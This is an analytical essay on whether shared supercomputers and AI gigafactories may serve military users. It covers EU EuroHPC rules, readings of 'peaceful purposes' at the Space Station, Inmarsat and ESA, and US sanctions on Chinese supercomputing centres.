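Horizon Europe, by contrast, still focuses exclusively on civil applications, except in one scheme that funds risky innovation by start-ups and other small companies. Grants and some other support under that scheme may now go to projects with potential dual uses, provided the projects also advance civilian uses. The scheme's fund for growing companies may invest in critical defence technologies. The legislators describe this as a targeted exception within the current EU budget, which runs to the end of 2027, and the Commission must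 monitor how it works. A university team with an ordinary Horizon grant is therefore still limited to civil work, whichever machine it uses.

### January 2026: the civilian focus disappears

Four weeks later, on 16 January 2026, the Council of the European Union removed the civilian focus from Article 16(1) of EuroHPC's law. The article now opens the supercomputers to public and private users, primarily for publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by smaller companies. "Public-sector applications" could easily include those of a defence ministry.

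None of the new law's 21 recitals explains the deletion. They discuss competitiveness, quantum computing, and how governments can use leftover recovery funds before a deadline. The 2021 law still contains Recital 50, with its civilian focus, although the article it explained has changed.

The deletion was also easy to make. EuroHPC's law is an ordinary Council regulation, so a qualified majority of governments could change it after the European Parliament had given an opinion, whereas amending CERN's convention requires every member's consent. The civilian focus in its 2021 form lasted four and a half years.

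The new law also created the gigafactories, so EuroHPC's law has never restricted a gigafactory to civilian use. The old civilian-use rule might not have covered them anyway. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* defines a "EuroHPC supercomputer" as a system that the Joint Undertaking owns or co-owns, whereas under the current plan the Union will buy time on gigafactory machines that others own.

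### Who controls access to a gigafactory

Article 12b, the new article on gigafactories, splits control over access between several bodies. The Union may cover up to 17 per cent of the investment in a gigafactory's computing equipment, by buying either part of the equipment or computing time of equal value. Participating states must at least match this. If each side pays 17 per cent, the Union and the states together get roughly a third of the capacity, and the consortium that builds the gigafactory can sell the rest.

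Article 12b(14) requires the Governing Board to set specific rules for the use of the Union's computing time by "projects and activities related to security", but does not define security. The older Article 17(9) says "security and defence", so a lawyer could argue that the shorter phrase covers cyber-defence and border agencies but not armies. The Board would probably read it more broadly, given what the EU had adopted on AI and defence a month earlier.

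The Board decides on these conditions by qualified majority. A decision needs the support of the Union and of at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65 per cent of those countries' combined population. A militarily neutral country such as Austria or Ireland could not on its own block a rule that admitted armed forces, although its taxpayers would help pay for the computing time those forces used.

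It is unclear whether the Board has adopted any security rules. Article 12b sets no deadline for them, and the passages on dual use and user screening in the July 2026 tender do not mention them. The Board also has little reason to hurry, because the first gigafactory may not open until 2028 or later. But a company deciding now whether to join a consortium cannot know which military projects the Union will want to run at a gigafactory.

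Article 12b already sets other access conditions. Users must live or be based in an EU country or a country associated with certain EU programmes. The Union's computing time is free for bodies governed by public law, which presumably include defence ministries, and for smaller companies' private innovation. The article imposes no general duty to publish results. Projects that build open frontier models can get free time and must make those models widely available to public authorities, with no exception for military ones.

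The Board's security rules will not apply to the time that national governments buy. In answers it published before the tender, EuroHPC JU told member states that it was up to them to "manage, allocate and use" their capacity. A government could give all of its share to its army. So the Union could write a strict rule for its own 17 per cent while military users took up a similar amount of the time that governments buy.

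### What the tender asks of bidders

EuroHPC opened the competition to build gigafactories at the end of July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) call for four medium-sized facilities and three large ones. The medium ones must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, and the large ones must grow from 40,000 to 100,000. EuroHPC expects each to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The Union has €1 billion for the first phase and hopes to add up to €4 billion from its next budget.

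The specifications neither admit nor exclude defence ministries by name. They describe the gigafactory as versatile infrastructure that should also support work "with potential dual-use implications". One passage gives "defence-related research" as an example of a sensitive workload, for which the operator must add physical security and meet EU cybersecurity standards. EuroHPC evidently expects some defence users, or at least wants bidders to be ready for them.

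However, the dual-use capability that the specifications ask for does not have to cover classified information. This probably excludes more military work than any other provision in the document, because intelligence agencies and weapons programmes routinely use classified data. An operator could offer a classified service anyway, but it would have to find the money and obtain the security clearances. Without such a service, a gigafactory could help an army with logistics, open research and early versions of a model, but the army would have to finish the sensitive work elsewhere.

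EuroHPC is much stricter about foreign influence. An entity under EU control must lead each consortium, and the site must be in the EU. Operators must screen access requests across the entire facility, including for any capacity they resell through large cloud companies. A public body made up of the Commission and the paying states must first approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the Union's interests or security. That body will also monitor what types of users get access.

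This rule restricts who can use the gigafactories, but it doesn't single out military users. EuroHPC used to check mainly whether work was civilian, but for gigafactories it checks mainly whether the people behind the work are European, or at least friendly to Europe. A French missile maker would therefore be a less obvious problem for the screeners than a Chinese car company.

EuroHPC has not yet awarded any contracts. It launched the tender in July 2026, five months later than it had hoped, and has since moved the deadlines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) set a closing date of 3 December 2026 for the large facilities and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. The later date was meant to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit their money. The winners will have up to 18 months from signing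 to start operating.

### The case for opening, and the objections

The EU's first stated reason for opening civil programmes to defence is Russia's war against Ukraine, which the European Parliament and Council of the European Union say has exposed member states to a high risk of conventional military threats. They also point to weaknesses in Europe's defence industry. Private investors avoid it because they consider it risky, and small defence companies find it harder to raise money than similar companies in other sectors. The legislators think existing programmes, including the European Defence Fund, lack the scale, flexibility and speed that the situation requires. They also expect civil and military work to benefit each other.

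I would separate the case for funding defence companies from the case for giving them machine time. The financial argument is fairly strong, since a start-up that cannot raise capital will not build anything, but it is much weaker evidence that defence companies are short of computing power. Without a global compute cap, they can rent chips from a commercial cloud, and the law gives no figures on how many have tried and failed. The spill-over argument also lacks figures.

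A better argument for giving defence users machine time is control. Many of the clouds that a European ministry could rent belong to American companies and are subject to American law. EuroHPC wants gigafactories to be immune from such outside interference, which has some value to an army. But classified data is excluded, which limits this benefit for the work where foreign access would do the most harm. Large cloud companies that buy capacity in a gigafactory may run their own services there without meeting all of the sovereignty conditions.

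The most obvious objection is that the EU already has a separate programme for military research, the European Defence Fund. If the fund is too slow, legislators could have fixed it and bought computers for it instead of changing the civil programmes. They did limit the exception in Horizon Europe to one scheme and one budget period, but EuroHPC's law has no similar limit.

Military users could also crowd out civil ones. On the older supercomputers, commercial work may take up at most a fifth of the Union's computing time. Article 12b sets no such cap on security projects in gigafactories and only requires the Board to correct a significant imbalance between types of users. A numerical cap would protect civil users better, because a ministry that calls its request urgent will usually get computing time ahead of a climate scientist.

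Glazov's objections to military research at DESY also apply here. His worry that an enemy might target the site is more serious for a gigafactory than for a physics laboratory, because seven sites would hold a large part of Europe's public AI capacity. Excluding military users would not make the sites safe, though, because an enemy might still attack them for their economic value.

EU governments also broadly agree on who threatens them, which the members of a global facility would not. Most belong to NATO, so Lithuania benefits from a stronger Polish army. The European Space Agency, which has a similar membership, has also moved towards defence. If a pooled facility included both Russia and Poland, or China and the United States, a growing threat would give each member a reason to keep the others' armies out.

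### A drone maker applies twice

Suppose a Bulgarian company with 40 employees makes survey drones for farms and reconnaissance drones for the army. It wants to train a model that steers a drone by comparing images from its camera with a map where satellite signals are weak or jammed. Both products need the same model, trained in the same run.

Whether the company can use Discoverer depends on what it intends. If it names the army drone in its application, PetaSC has to refuse. If it applies for the farm drone alone, it can buy commercial time, certify that the work is civilian and keep the results confidential. Free research access would suit the company badly, because it would have to publish the results and use them for non-profit purposes.

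Suppose the army places an order a year after the training run. The company then needs written permission to put the model in the army's drone, and under the policy it is unlikely to get it. It could copy the file without permission. PetaSC would probably never find out, and if it did, it could refuse the company more time on the machine but could not take the model back. If the company had planned the army version all along, it would have broken the rule from the first day, even though the files on the machine would be exactly the same.

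At a gigafactory, the company would have three ways in:

- It could ask for some of the Union's time, which is free for small companies' private innovation. Nothing in Article 12b requires it to certify civilian use, but the Board's security rules might add conditions for the army version.
- If Bulgaria buys time, the company could ask its own government, which may well want the army to have better drones.
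- It could pay the operator for commercial capacity, subject to the operator's terms and its screening of users.

The company could probably state openly that the army was a customer. The gigafactory would not have to accept any classified footage the army supplied for training, so the company might train the base model there and finish training it on the army's own computers.

If a Chinese investor then bought the company and closed its military business, Discoverer's ban would no longer exclude it. Its drones would be only for farms, and the policy excludes owners only if they are under EU sanctions or embargoes. But the gigafactory's screeners would have more reason to hesitate over the company than when it supplied an army.

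## Space organisations: what "peaceful purposes" has allowed

The EU had to amend a law to remove the civilian focus from its supercomputers, but the European Space Agency (ESA) took on defence work in November 2025 without changing its founding convention, which still limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes". It could do this because states have disagreed since the 1950s about whether military use can be peaceful. Similar phrases appear in the founding treaties of the International Space Station and of Inmarsat, which began as a satellite communications service for ships, and the members of each handled the disagreement differently.

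### Two readings of one word

On the non-military reading, an activity is peaceful only if it has no military sponsor or purpose. On the non-aggressive reading, armed forces may do whatever the United Nations Charter allows. The Charter bans the threat or use of force but preserves each state's right to defend itself, so a satellite that watches for an enemy attack is peaceful on the non-aggressive reading but not on the non-military one.

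The non-military reading draws support from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". Petras (2001), in *The Convergence of U.S. Military and Commercial Space Activities*, a law thesis written with US Air Force support, says that the drafters of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty adapted the phrase from the Antarctic Treaty. But the Outer Space Treaty reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies exclusively for peaceful purposes. In orbit, it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Washington lawyer Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/ "Peaceful Uses" in the Exploration and Use*, concludes that it allows reconnaissance satellites and even defensive lasers in orbit.

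American officials sometimes seemed to favour reading "peaceful" as non-military until the spring of 1958, when they could see that reconnaissance satellites were coming. The law that created NASA that year commits American space activities both to peaceful purposes and to contributing to national defence. The Soviet Union argued in public that peaceful meant non-military while it built its own military satellites, and by late 1963 it had stopped its diplomatic campaign against the American ones. Later American policy has been open about including security uses. In the version that SpaceNews' *National Space Policy* reproduces, "peaceful purposes" allow activities in pursuit of national security.

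As of 2001, no state had formally protested against the American reading of "peaceful purposes" in space. That lack of protest has some weight in international law, but less than it might, because at first only two states were active in space and both had military satellites. The space lawyer Bin Cheng, whom Petras cites, thinks the American reading began as a mistake about how much of outer space the 1967 treaty reserves for peaceful use.

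The choice of reading matters a great deal in ordinary cases. Suppose several states share a system that photographs a border valley every few hours and runs software to pick out roads and vehicles. The two readings would sort the requests like this:

| Request | Non-military reading | Non-aggressive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A civil protection agency maps flooded roads | Admit | Admit |
| The army maps the same roads to deliver relief | Refuse | Admit |
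| The army counts a neighbour's tanks to get warning of an attack | Refuse | Admit |
| The army picks targets while fighting off an invasion | Refuse | Admit |
| The army picks targets for an invasion of its own | Refuse | Refuse |

The army's last three requests could all use the same photographs and software. To tell these requests apart, the operator would have to know what the army was planning or decide who had started a war, and two members at war with each other would disagree about that. The non-military reading is easier to apply because the operator mostly needs to know who the customer is. But it also excludes the army's flood relief work, and a civilian agency could get around it by passing its pictures to the army.

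### The Space Station: whoever supplied the module decides

In 1984 President Reagan invited American allies to help build a space station, and NASA's administrator, James Beggs, toured their capitals to discuss it. Almost everywhere he went, his hosts worried about how involved the American military would be. Beggs told them, in an answer quoted in the historian John Logsdon's *Together In Orbit*, that NASA's budget would pay for the whole station, with no national-security money. National-security users could still work there like anyone else, provided they kept to "peaceful, nonaggressive functions".

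The allies had therefore heard the American interpretation of "peaceful purposes" before they joined. The negotiations still nearly collapsed in December 1986, when the United States asserted a right to do military research on the station. In *U.S., Europe Still Far Apart After Talks on Space Station*, Marsh calls this a major stumbling block and quotes an ESA official who said after a round of talks that the American position had not changed at all.

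*Beyond the ISS* (Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest short account of the deadlock. Peggy Finarelli had worked on the project at NASA from the start. The Pentagon insisted on being free to do national-security work on the American parts of the station without other countries' approval or review. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted the text to say "exclusively peaceful purposes", which they understood to rule out any military-sponsored activity. When Russia joined the project in the 1990s, it took much the same view as the United States.

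The governments signed an agreement in 1988 and a new one, with Russia, in 1998. The 1998 text, a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), describes a "civil" station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". So the allies got "civil" but not "exclusively", and the agreement does not define "peaceful".

Under Article 9(3)(b), the partner that provides an element, such as a laboratory module, determines whether a planned use of that element is peaceful. The United States therefore decides whether the Pentagon's use of the American laboratory is peaceful, while Europe decides for its Columbus laboratory and may interpret the term more strictly.

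Under the same sentence, however, no partner may use this power to stop another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure. Europe can refuse to house a military experiment in Columbus, but it can't ask the others to withhold shared resources such as electricity from the same experiment in the American module.

The United States and Europe put their readings of "peaceful purposes" on record in 1988. The chief American negotiator said that the United States could use its own elements, and its allocation of shared resources, for national security, and that it alone would judge whether a use was allowed. The European delegation replied that "peaceful" meant civil, non-military projects, and that Europe would follow the ESA convention for the parts it supplied. The partners accepted a procedure for working with both definitions.

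Petras thinks the American definition won anyway. He argues that if the partners had all meant "non-military", they would not have needed Article 9(3)(b) or the reference to international law. I find the argument from Article 9(3)(b) weak, because partners who agreed on a non-military rule would still need someone to apply it to mixed cases, such as an air force doctor who studies bone loss in astronauts. The clause is better evidence that the partners disagreed than that they accepted the American definition.

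The agreement is oddly strict about users from countries outside the partnership. Article 9(3)(a) requires every partner's consent for such a user, whatever the user's purpose. A single partner could therefore block a Brazilian university's plant-growth experiment, while the American defence department needs only its own government's consent to work in an American module.

It is unclear whether one partner could challenge another's finding that a use is peaceful. The agreement lets any partner request consultations on "any matter arising out of Space Station cooperation", and some disputes can go on to mediation or arbitration. Petras asks whether these provisions cover such a challenge or whether the supplying partner's decision is final, but leaves the question open. The American statement of 1988 suggests how the United States would answer it.

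### Inmarsat: navies in peace and war

States founded Inmarsat in 1979 as the International Maritime Satellite Organization, mainly to improve communications at sea and help ships in distress. Article 3(3) of its convention requires it to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* (Auckenthaler, 1995), written by Inmarsat's general counsel, describes the system. By then Inmarsat had 79 member states, but telephone companies and other bodies chosen by those states paid for the satellites and ran them commercially. More than 50,000 terminals were registered, some small enough to fit in a briefcase.

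Inmarsat could not apply the Space Station's solution, because its satellites were a common system and no country had supplied its own part. It needed one interpretation of "peaceful purposes" for everyone. Its lawyers concluded that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress and safety calls and for other humanitarian purposes.

This old rule fits neither the non-military nor the non-aggressive reading of "peaceful purposes". A navy at peace could apparently make calls like any other customer, which the non-military reading would forbid. But a frigate defending its own coast lost its ordinary service once fighting began, as did its attacker, although the non-aggressive reading treats self-defence as peaceful. The lawyers based the test on whether a ship was fighting, which outsiders can often observe, rather than on who was in the right.

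In the wars of the 1980s, then, a warship in combat was allowed to call for help over Inmarsat but not to use it to coordinate an attack. Auckenthaler does not say how well navies followed this rule or how Inmarsat would have detected violations.

By 1995 the lawyers had changed their minds, and Inmarsat allowed use by peacekeeping and "peace-making" forces acting under UN Security Council authority, even if they had to fight to accomplish their mission. Auckenthaler cites an article by his colleague von Noorden for the legal reasoning. The IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation*, a weaker source, attributes the new interpretation jointly to the member states and Inmarsat's staff.

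Practice in the 1990s roughly matched the new rule. American and allied forces used Inmarsat in the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, and UN peacekeepers later used it in Somalia, Bosnia and Croatia. Auckenthaler still called the change recent four years after the Gulf War, so armed forces may well have been using Inmarsat this way before lawyers accepted it.

Gantt treats naval use of Inmarsat as evidence for the non-aggressive reading, and he is right that it counts against the non-military one. But even the new rule is narrower than the American position. The Charter allows a country to defend itself without a Security Council mandate, but the rule would apparently still limit its warships to distress calls and humanitarian messages while it does so.

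Inmarsat also did a lot of ordinary military business. Gregson's *Comsat Wins Navy Contract* reports that the American company Comsat won a five-year contract, worth up to $111.9 million, to provide Inmarsat service to any of the US Navy's 11 deployed battle groups. A battle group with a terminal on board does not have to apply again when a war begins, and the satellite keeps carrying its calls. To stop them, someone at Inmarsat would have to notice that the group was fighting, establish that it had no UN mandate and be willing to cut off a large customer.

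Intelsat, a similar organisation for international telephone and television links, had a rule that was easier to apply because nobody had to judge whether a use was peaceful. Its agreement barred military purposes only from "specialised" services, which seem to have been those that needed special equipment on the satellite. Armed forces could use the ordinary public service on the same terms as everyone else, and Gantt notes that nobody could in practice tell government traffic from private traffic on it. The EU's gigafactory tender comes close to Intelsat's rule, and avoids the same judgement, by not requiring operators to handle classified data.

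Later amendments made Inmarsat's treaty organisation, now the International Mobile Satellite Organization, the overseer of the companies that provide maritime distress services. The Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad records that the organisation must still "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". That wording binds the organisation, not the companies that sell the calls.

### ESA: the same phrase, read differently

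The European delegation of 1988 relied on Article II of the ESA convention, under which the agency promotes space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". It took those words to mean non-military. In 2025, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, took the same words to include defence. Space4Peace's *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, a campaign group's copy of a news report, quotes him as saying that the convention needed no change because the member states had discussed the matter at length the year before. He said the best proof that they accepted his interpretation was that they had asked him to propose a programme.

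The programme is called European Resilience from Space. Aschbacher first spoke about it publicly in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *In historic shift, ESA poised to take on defense role* (2025). In June the ESA Council passed a resolution allowing the agency to develop the programme, and ESA (2025) described the programme's aims as "resilience and security". By the time ministers met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November, the agency was using the word "defence".

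At that meeting the ministers approved a record €22.3 billion for ESA overall. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) puts the new programme at €1.35 billion over three years and calls it the first ESA money for an initiative that supports defence in space. ESA (2025) welcomed a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change. The ministers had adopted the same adjective, "non-aggressive", that Beggs took to the allied capitals 41 years earlier.

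The first funding goes to almost exactly the task in the table above. Countries will pool and share detailed, frequent satellite images, and ESA will help fill gaps in their satellites' coverage. Navigation signals from low orbit and secure communications will support the system, which is also meant to become the first part of a planned EU observation service for governments. Under the reading that Europe defended in 1988, ESA could have supplied only the flood maps in that table, but it can now offer the tank count too.

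Two serious arguments support the change. The first is that the old reading never matched how satellites are used. According to a paper from the Robert Schuman Foundation, most space activities have been dual use from the outset, so a weather or mapping satellite built for civilians has always been useful to armies. The second is that members can decide what their treaty means. International law takes account of how states apply a treaty after they sign it, and here the member states have discussed the new reading and paid for a programme based on it.

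But governments' funding of a programme is better evidence of what they want than of what their treaty means. Defence24's *ESA launches into European defence* says that the agency was never meant to contribute to defence and credits Aschbacher with breaking a long-standing taboo. National parliaments that approved the convention on the old understanding did not get a vote on a new text. In 1995, Auckenthaler answered a similar objection at Inmarsat, on the unrelated question of whether it could set up a company. He argued that the founders' intentions should not override the political will of the present members. He also favoured avoiding amendments because one set had taken four years to come into force and another was still waiting after more than six.

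This weakens the case for relying on a treaty that is hard to amend. CERN's clause has survived in part because every member must agree to change it, but it also names "military requirements", which leaves much less to interpret. If a pooled facility's founding treaty said only "peaceful purposes", its members could reverse the meaning of that phrase over fifty years without amending the text.

ESA does have one protection for members that object to the new programme, which is that contributing is optional. Neutral members such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland can stay out of it and remain in ESA. The ministers left subscriptions open into 2026 to give states time to accommodate the programme. ESA and Poland are also considering a new centre in Poland for security and dual-use work, so the agency may soon have permanent staff and buildings for it.

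### If each contributor judges its own share

In all three organisations, the people who interpreted the clause had a stake in the answer. The Space Station's partners each decide whether the uses of their own modules are peaceful. At Inmarsat the staff, probably with the member states, interpreted a limit on their own customers. At ESA the director general proposed a reading that let his agency grow, and the governments that wanted the programme agreed. No court or other outside body ruled on these interpretations.

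The Space Station's version is the most likely model for rival states because it let governments sign while openly disagreeing about what "peaceful" meant. Cline and colleagues call this "constructive ambiguity" and recommend it for getting past an impasse. A treaty on pooled compute could use it too, by letting each state decide what counts as peaceful on the chips it supplies.

Suppose three states build a pool of 100,000 chips. Country A supplies 50,000 and reads "peaceful" as non-aggressive. B supplies 30,000 and C supplies 20,000, and both read it as non-military. A also supplies the network connecting the sites, and in return may use 20,000 of the chips belonging to B and C. Under the Space Station agreement, partners that provide infrastructure likewise receive a share of the others' laboratories.

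A has 50,000 chips. Its scientists need 30,000 and its army wants 40,000. B and C refuse to run the army's work, as they are entitled to. A therefore moves climate and medical research that needs 20,000 chips onto their machines and runs the rest of its research on 10,000 of its own. That leaves 40,000 chips for the army. B and C run no military jobs, but half of the army's computing power depends on their taking A's civilian research.

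This is a bigger problem for computing than for a space station. An experiment built for one laboratory module may not fit in another, and astronauts' time is limited. A computing job can often move to another site overnight, and so can a finished model. For example, A could train a general image-recognition model for crop surveys on B's chips, copy it home and adapt it there to recognise tanks.

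The size of a job would also matter. If a training run needed 80,000 chips at once, A would have to use B's machines or C's, and both countries could refuse to take part in military work. Self-judgement would thus give each army access to roughly as much compute as its own country contributed, so the biggest contributor's army would get the most. The strictest reading of "peaceful" would apply only to jobs too large for one contributor. A poor country that paid in cash and supplied no chips would have no machines whose use it could judge, so its defence ministry's access would depend on how the countries with chips interpreted "peaceful".

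Under a global compute cap, the arrangement would come close to a military exemption for the states that supply the most hardware. The treaty would allow their armies to use large clusters, and the other members would have no right to ask what the clusters were used for. C might reasonably question why it had given up the option of building its own clusters.

The members could fix part of this without agreeing on what "peaceful" means, by reducing a state's claim on other members' chips by one for each chip its military users take up at home. In the example, A would have to fit its scientists and its army onto 50,000 chips, and the army would get 20,000 instead of 40,000. The rule would have to count chips by user, since A considers all of its work peaceful. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the army was using, but not what it was computing, and a defence ministry might be willing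 to disclose that number.

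## National computing centres with civil and military users: China, the United States and Britain

The three-country pool would have to count chips by user, which is easiest where one operator schedules every job, as at national computing centres. Some of these centres serve universities, companies and armed forces on the same machines. This can harm civilian users in China, because the United States has restricted whole centres' access to American technology over suspected military work. The American and British resources for AI research are more focused on open science, but both have ties to defence or security bodies.

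### What China's centres do

The oldest centre, in Tianjin, opened in 2009. China Daily's *A decade of benefits from supercomputer Tianhe-1* cites an employee as saying the machine ran more than 8,000 jobs a day for almost 6,000 public and private customers. The employee put the economic benefit to companies over ten years at about 10 billion yuan ($1.45 billion).

South China Morning Post's *China’s blacklisted supercomputer organisations* describes four more centres, which do much the same kind of work:

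- Wuxi offers computing for medicine, marine science, oil and gas exploration and financial analysis.
- Shenzhen has sold supercomputing since 2012 and cloud services since 2013. In its first decade it served more than 30,000 clients in China and Southeast Asia.
- Zhengzhou provides computing and data processing to companies and universities.
- Jinan had 142 research staff at the end of 2019 and works on new energy and information security, among other things.

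The Tianjin centre also has defence agencies among its clients, according to Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. Dakota Cary, a security consultant interviewed by Yee, thinks most of the centre's customers would have little reason to run their own supercomputer. This applies equally to a chemist and to a weapons designer who needs a big simulation twice a year.

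### Three American listings

The Entity List is an American register of foreign entities that need special permission to receive goods, software or know-how covered by US export rules. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide which entities to list. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that an entity is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy interests. They can add an entity by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

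The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) listed the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university. NUDT had used American processors and boards to build the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 for the centres. The notice says that these machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" but gives no evidence. Officials would consider each licence application on its merits, so a centre could in principle still buy American parts for weather forecasting.

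The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) listed the computer maker Sugon, three chip companies tied to Sugon by ownership, and an institute in Wuxi that belonged to a research arm of the Chinese army's General Staff. It added no national centre. Its reasons are more specific than those given in 2015. Sugon, for example, had publicly acknowledged that its computers had military users.

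NUDT had meanwhile kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence science and technology", so the alias hid little, but an exporter who checked only for the listed English name would have missed it. The bureau added the alias and the addresses to the list, and from then on NUDT's licence applications faced a presumption of denial.

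In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three chip designers. It set a presumption of denial on export licences for all seven and gave the same reason for each, that their work helped Chinese military bodies, the country's "destabilizing" military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Because of that "and/or", nobody outside the American government can tell whether the Jinan centre had helped to design a warhead or had rented time to an army hospital. The government may well have had better evidence that it kept secret.

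The South China Morning Post counted seven national centres in China at the time, all of which were by then on the list. Yee also mentions a hub in Chengdu, which appears in none of the three notices.

### Phytium and the hypersonics centre

The best public account of how a civilian centre can feed military work concerns Phytium, one of the chip designers listed in 2021. It comes from a Washington Post investigation, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) reproduced. According to the report, Phytium's chips powered a supercomputer at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), a wind-tunnel complex under a major general. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and their designers have to analyse heat, lift and drag for hundreds or thousands of shapes. The evidence for the different parts of the story varies a lot:

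| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Tianjin centre, the city government and a state conglomerate founded Phytium in 2014 | Business registration records |
| CARDC ran calculations on Phytium's chips | CARDC's own papers from 2018 and 2019 |
| CARDC does research on hypersonic weapons | Former American officials, and researchers in the United States and Australia |
| The computer with Phytium's chips simulated hypersonic missiles | Former officials and analysts, many of them anonymous; the papers do not discuss such weapons |

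The last claim is plausible. CARDC has been on the Entity List since 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation, and it would be expected to use its best computer on its most urgent problem. But the claim is inferred from who owns the machine and what else the owner does. A wind-tunnel centre also has ordinary reasons to simulate airflow, as does the aircraft maker that builds both airliners and fighters.

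Phytium had promised Alchip, a Taiwanese company that finished its designs and dealt with the manufacturer, TSMC, in writing that its chips were not for military use. Phytium also told Alchip that its clients were civilians and that the chips in question were for commercial servers and personal computers. TSMC said that, as far as it knew, none of its products were destined for military use. CARDC's papers cast doubt on Phytium's promise, although the chips could have reached CARDC through a reseller.

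None of this trade was illegal at the time. Alchip had a signed civilian-use clause much like the ones CERN puts in its licences, but apparently no practical way to check where the chips went. The operator of a pooled facility would know whose account a job came from, but not where the finished model went.

### What a listing costs everyone else

An exporter that sells processors to a supercomputing centre cannot restrict them to drug research, since the same processor may run a cancer study in the morning and a missile simulation in the afternoon. A government that wants to keep its chips out of missile work therefore has to block sales to the whole centre. If, for example, 60 of the Tianjin centre's 6,000 customers did military work, blocking sales would also deny new American hardware and software to the other 5,940.

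Within days of the 2021 listing, South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Phytium. Phytium had to supply its servers from existing stocks of advanced chips, because Chinese factories could not yet make them in bulk. Its customers included banks, telecoms companies and energy firms. Alchip's shares fell by a quarter. Taiwan's government said its chip companies would follow the American rules, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says its chip firms will adhere to new U.S. rules* (2021).

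The sanctions may have done less harm to military work. Observers quoted in Chen and Liu's *US sanctions against Chinese supercomputer centres may have limited impact, observers say* expected the centres to lose access to the most advanced hardware but saw little immediate effect on weapons. This is plausible because the machines already installed kept working and a government can give its weapons programmes priority. If so, civilian users bore most of the shortage. Nobody seems to have measured how many projects they delayed or moved elsewhere.

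A listed centre can ask for removal and offer commitments in return, which could include giving up its military customers. It would then have to persuade every department on the committee, including Defense.

Civilian users also share the risks that military customers attract. In February 2026 an anonymous seller advertised more than 10 petabytes of data, supposedly from the Tianjin centre. The samples included documents marked "secret" and renderings of bombs and missiles. The seller linked the data to NUDT, to the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, which builds fighters, and to the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which builds airliners. CNN could not verify where the data came from, but experts who looked at samples thought they were genuine. The hacker claimed to have broken in through a compromised remote-access service and copied files for about six months. If that is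 true, a university's unpublished medical research was as exposed as the missile designs, which gave thieves a much stronger reason to break in.

### Chinese chips after the listings

Five years after its listing, the Shenzhen centre had the fastest supercomputer in the world's main public ranking. The TOP500 (2026) list for June put its new machine, LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test. That is more than 20 per cent faster than the second-placed El Capitan in California, and roughly 24 times the speed of the Wuxi machine that led China's entries in 2020. LineShine was still first in the TOP500 (2026) list for November. The Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center built LineShine, and the 2021 notice gives that name as an alias of the listed centre.

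Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, says that hardware development began in 2023 and that the processor is a custom Chinese one. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* calls the processors domestically designed. Domestically designed processors could still be made in a foreign factory, and Dongarra notes that neither the manufacturer nor the production process is public. The National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, which went on the list in 2015, has also replaced its old machine. It now advertises a successor to Tianhe-2 and says it is extending its services abroad.

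LineShine is less impressive for AI. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cites experts who think the ranking may show more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its place in the AI race. Dongarra gives its theoretical peak as 11 exaflops at the lower precision common in AI training, or about 11,000 H100s. Europe's JUPITER has more than twice that. LineShine would still far exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets for unmonitored clusters.

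Dongarra describes only scientific or industrial uses, such as kilometre-scale climate forecasts, earthquake simulation and a search through 10 trillion possible drug compounds. One use is simulating the airflow around a complete aircraft, but he does not say what kind of aircraft.

It is hard to tell from this evidence whether the listings succeeded. They may have delayed the centres by years, and they stopped legal sales of American parts for work that American officials suspected was military. But the United States has also lost influence, because it cannot threaten to withhold parts from a centre that no longer needs them. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* makes a similar point about LineShine's all-domestic design.

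The outside world also learned less about Chinese machines. In November 2020, China had 214 of the 500 systems in the ranking. It then stopped submitting its largest ones, although scientific papers revealed at least two at or near LineShine's class. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, that they were not allowed to submit these machines because the aim was to avoid American attention. This is a serious loss because a global compute cap depends on knowing where the large machines are. If a pooled facility shuts out a whole national centre, that centre is likely to become less open about what it builds.

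### The American resource: defence agencies as partners

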